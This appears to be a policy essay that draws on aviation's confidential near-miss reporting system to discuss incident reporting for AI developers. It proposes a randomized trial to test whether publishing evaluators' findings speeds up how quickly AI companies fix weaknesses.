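In December 1974 TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board (Hooey, 2021, *Aviation Safety Reporting System*). Six weeks earlier, pilots from another airline had misunderstood the same air traffic control instruction and barely missed the mountain. According to *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*, that airline warned its own crews, but nobody told the other airlines.

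The United States then set up a confidential system for reporting near misses. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others send reports to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the reports. The FAA, the aviation regulator, pays for the system and gives limited immunity from penalties to people who report. By October 2021 NASA had received more than 1.8 million reports, according to Hooey's presentation *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* (2021).

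Supporters of confidential reporting argue that people admit mistakes only when it is safe to. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines incident reporting in nine American industries. Wei and Heim say that few systems aim both to learn from mistakes and to hold people accountable for them, because a person who fears a fine is unlikely to volunteer a report. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a voluntary reporting hub for AI, based partly on the aviation system. The surgeons of northern New England also improved while keeping their individual results confidential.

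The aviation reporting system would be hard to copy in AI. NASA receives about 100,000 reports a year from a large industry, so removing names usually hides who was involved. There are only a few frontier AI developers, so an unusual detail could easily identify the company. Aviation reports also come from individuals, and an AI company's employees would need protection from their employer as well as from the regulator. Companies could instead share incidents with each other, but Cotra says that private sharing of evidence between AI companies has been tried and is very difficult.

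Confidential reports also leave the public with no way to tell whether a company has acted on them, and hospitals in Wisconsin did less about poor results when only they had seen them. Aviation itself doesn't rely on confidential reports alone, since accident investigators uncovered the near miss before the TWA crash. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for learning and for accountability. An AI company's staff could report near misses in confidence while outside evaluators publish their findings.

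### Predictions and a possible trial

As assessments become more common, researchers could test many of these claims.

| Claim | What should happen if it is true |
|---|---|
| Publicity adds something to private feedback | Companies fix a weakness sooner when its publication is near |
| Companies tune models to known tests | Scores rise faster on published tests than on secret tests of the same behaviour |
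| Companies neglect what nobody assesses | Safeguards outside an assessment's scope do worse when evaluators later test them without warning |
| Rules that apply at release keep models internal | The time between a model's first internal use and its release grows after such a rule takes effect |
| Publication discourages companies from looking for problems | After a harsh public report, a company discloses fewer incidents, while outsiders find as many as before |

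Comparing whole companies would rarely settle these questions. Suppose two of four companies, chosen at random, had their results published early and the other two late. Even if the timing made no difference, both early companies would improve more than both late ones one time in six.

A better trial would compare individual weaknesses within each company. Evaluators would report every weakness to the company at once, then publish a random half after two months and the rest after eight. After six months, evaluators who didn't know which group a weakness belonged to would test whether the company had fixed it. With 60 weaknesses across four companies, the trial would have roughly a two-in-three chance of detecting an effect if earlier publication raised the share fixed from 50 to 80 per cent. It would probably miss a rise from 50 to 60 per cent. METR found several new weaknesses in three weeks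 at Anthropic, so collecting 60 might take a year or more.

The comparison could exaggerate the benefit of publicity if engineers rushed to fix the weaknesses due for early publication and neglected the rest. To check for this, evaluators could publish all of a company's findings early in some randomly chosen quarters and late in others, then compare the total number fixed. The comparison could also understate the benefit, because a company has a reason to fix every weakness if it knows they will all be published eventually. A similar problem arose in Ontario, where the hospitals whose results were delayed started work before those results came out.

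Evaluators would have to leave out details that could help an attacker, and allow more time for weaknesses that a company couldn't safely fix within two months. The companies would need to agree to these rules before the assessment began. Otherwise they could ask to delay the most embarrassing findings, and the two groups would no longer be comparable.
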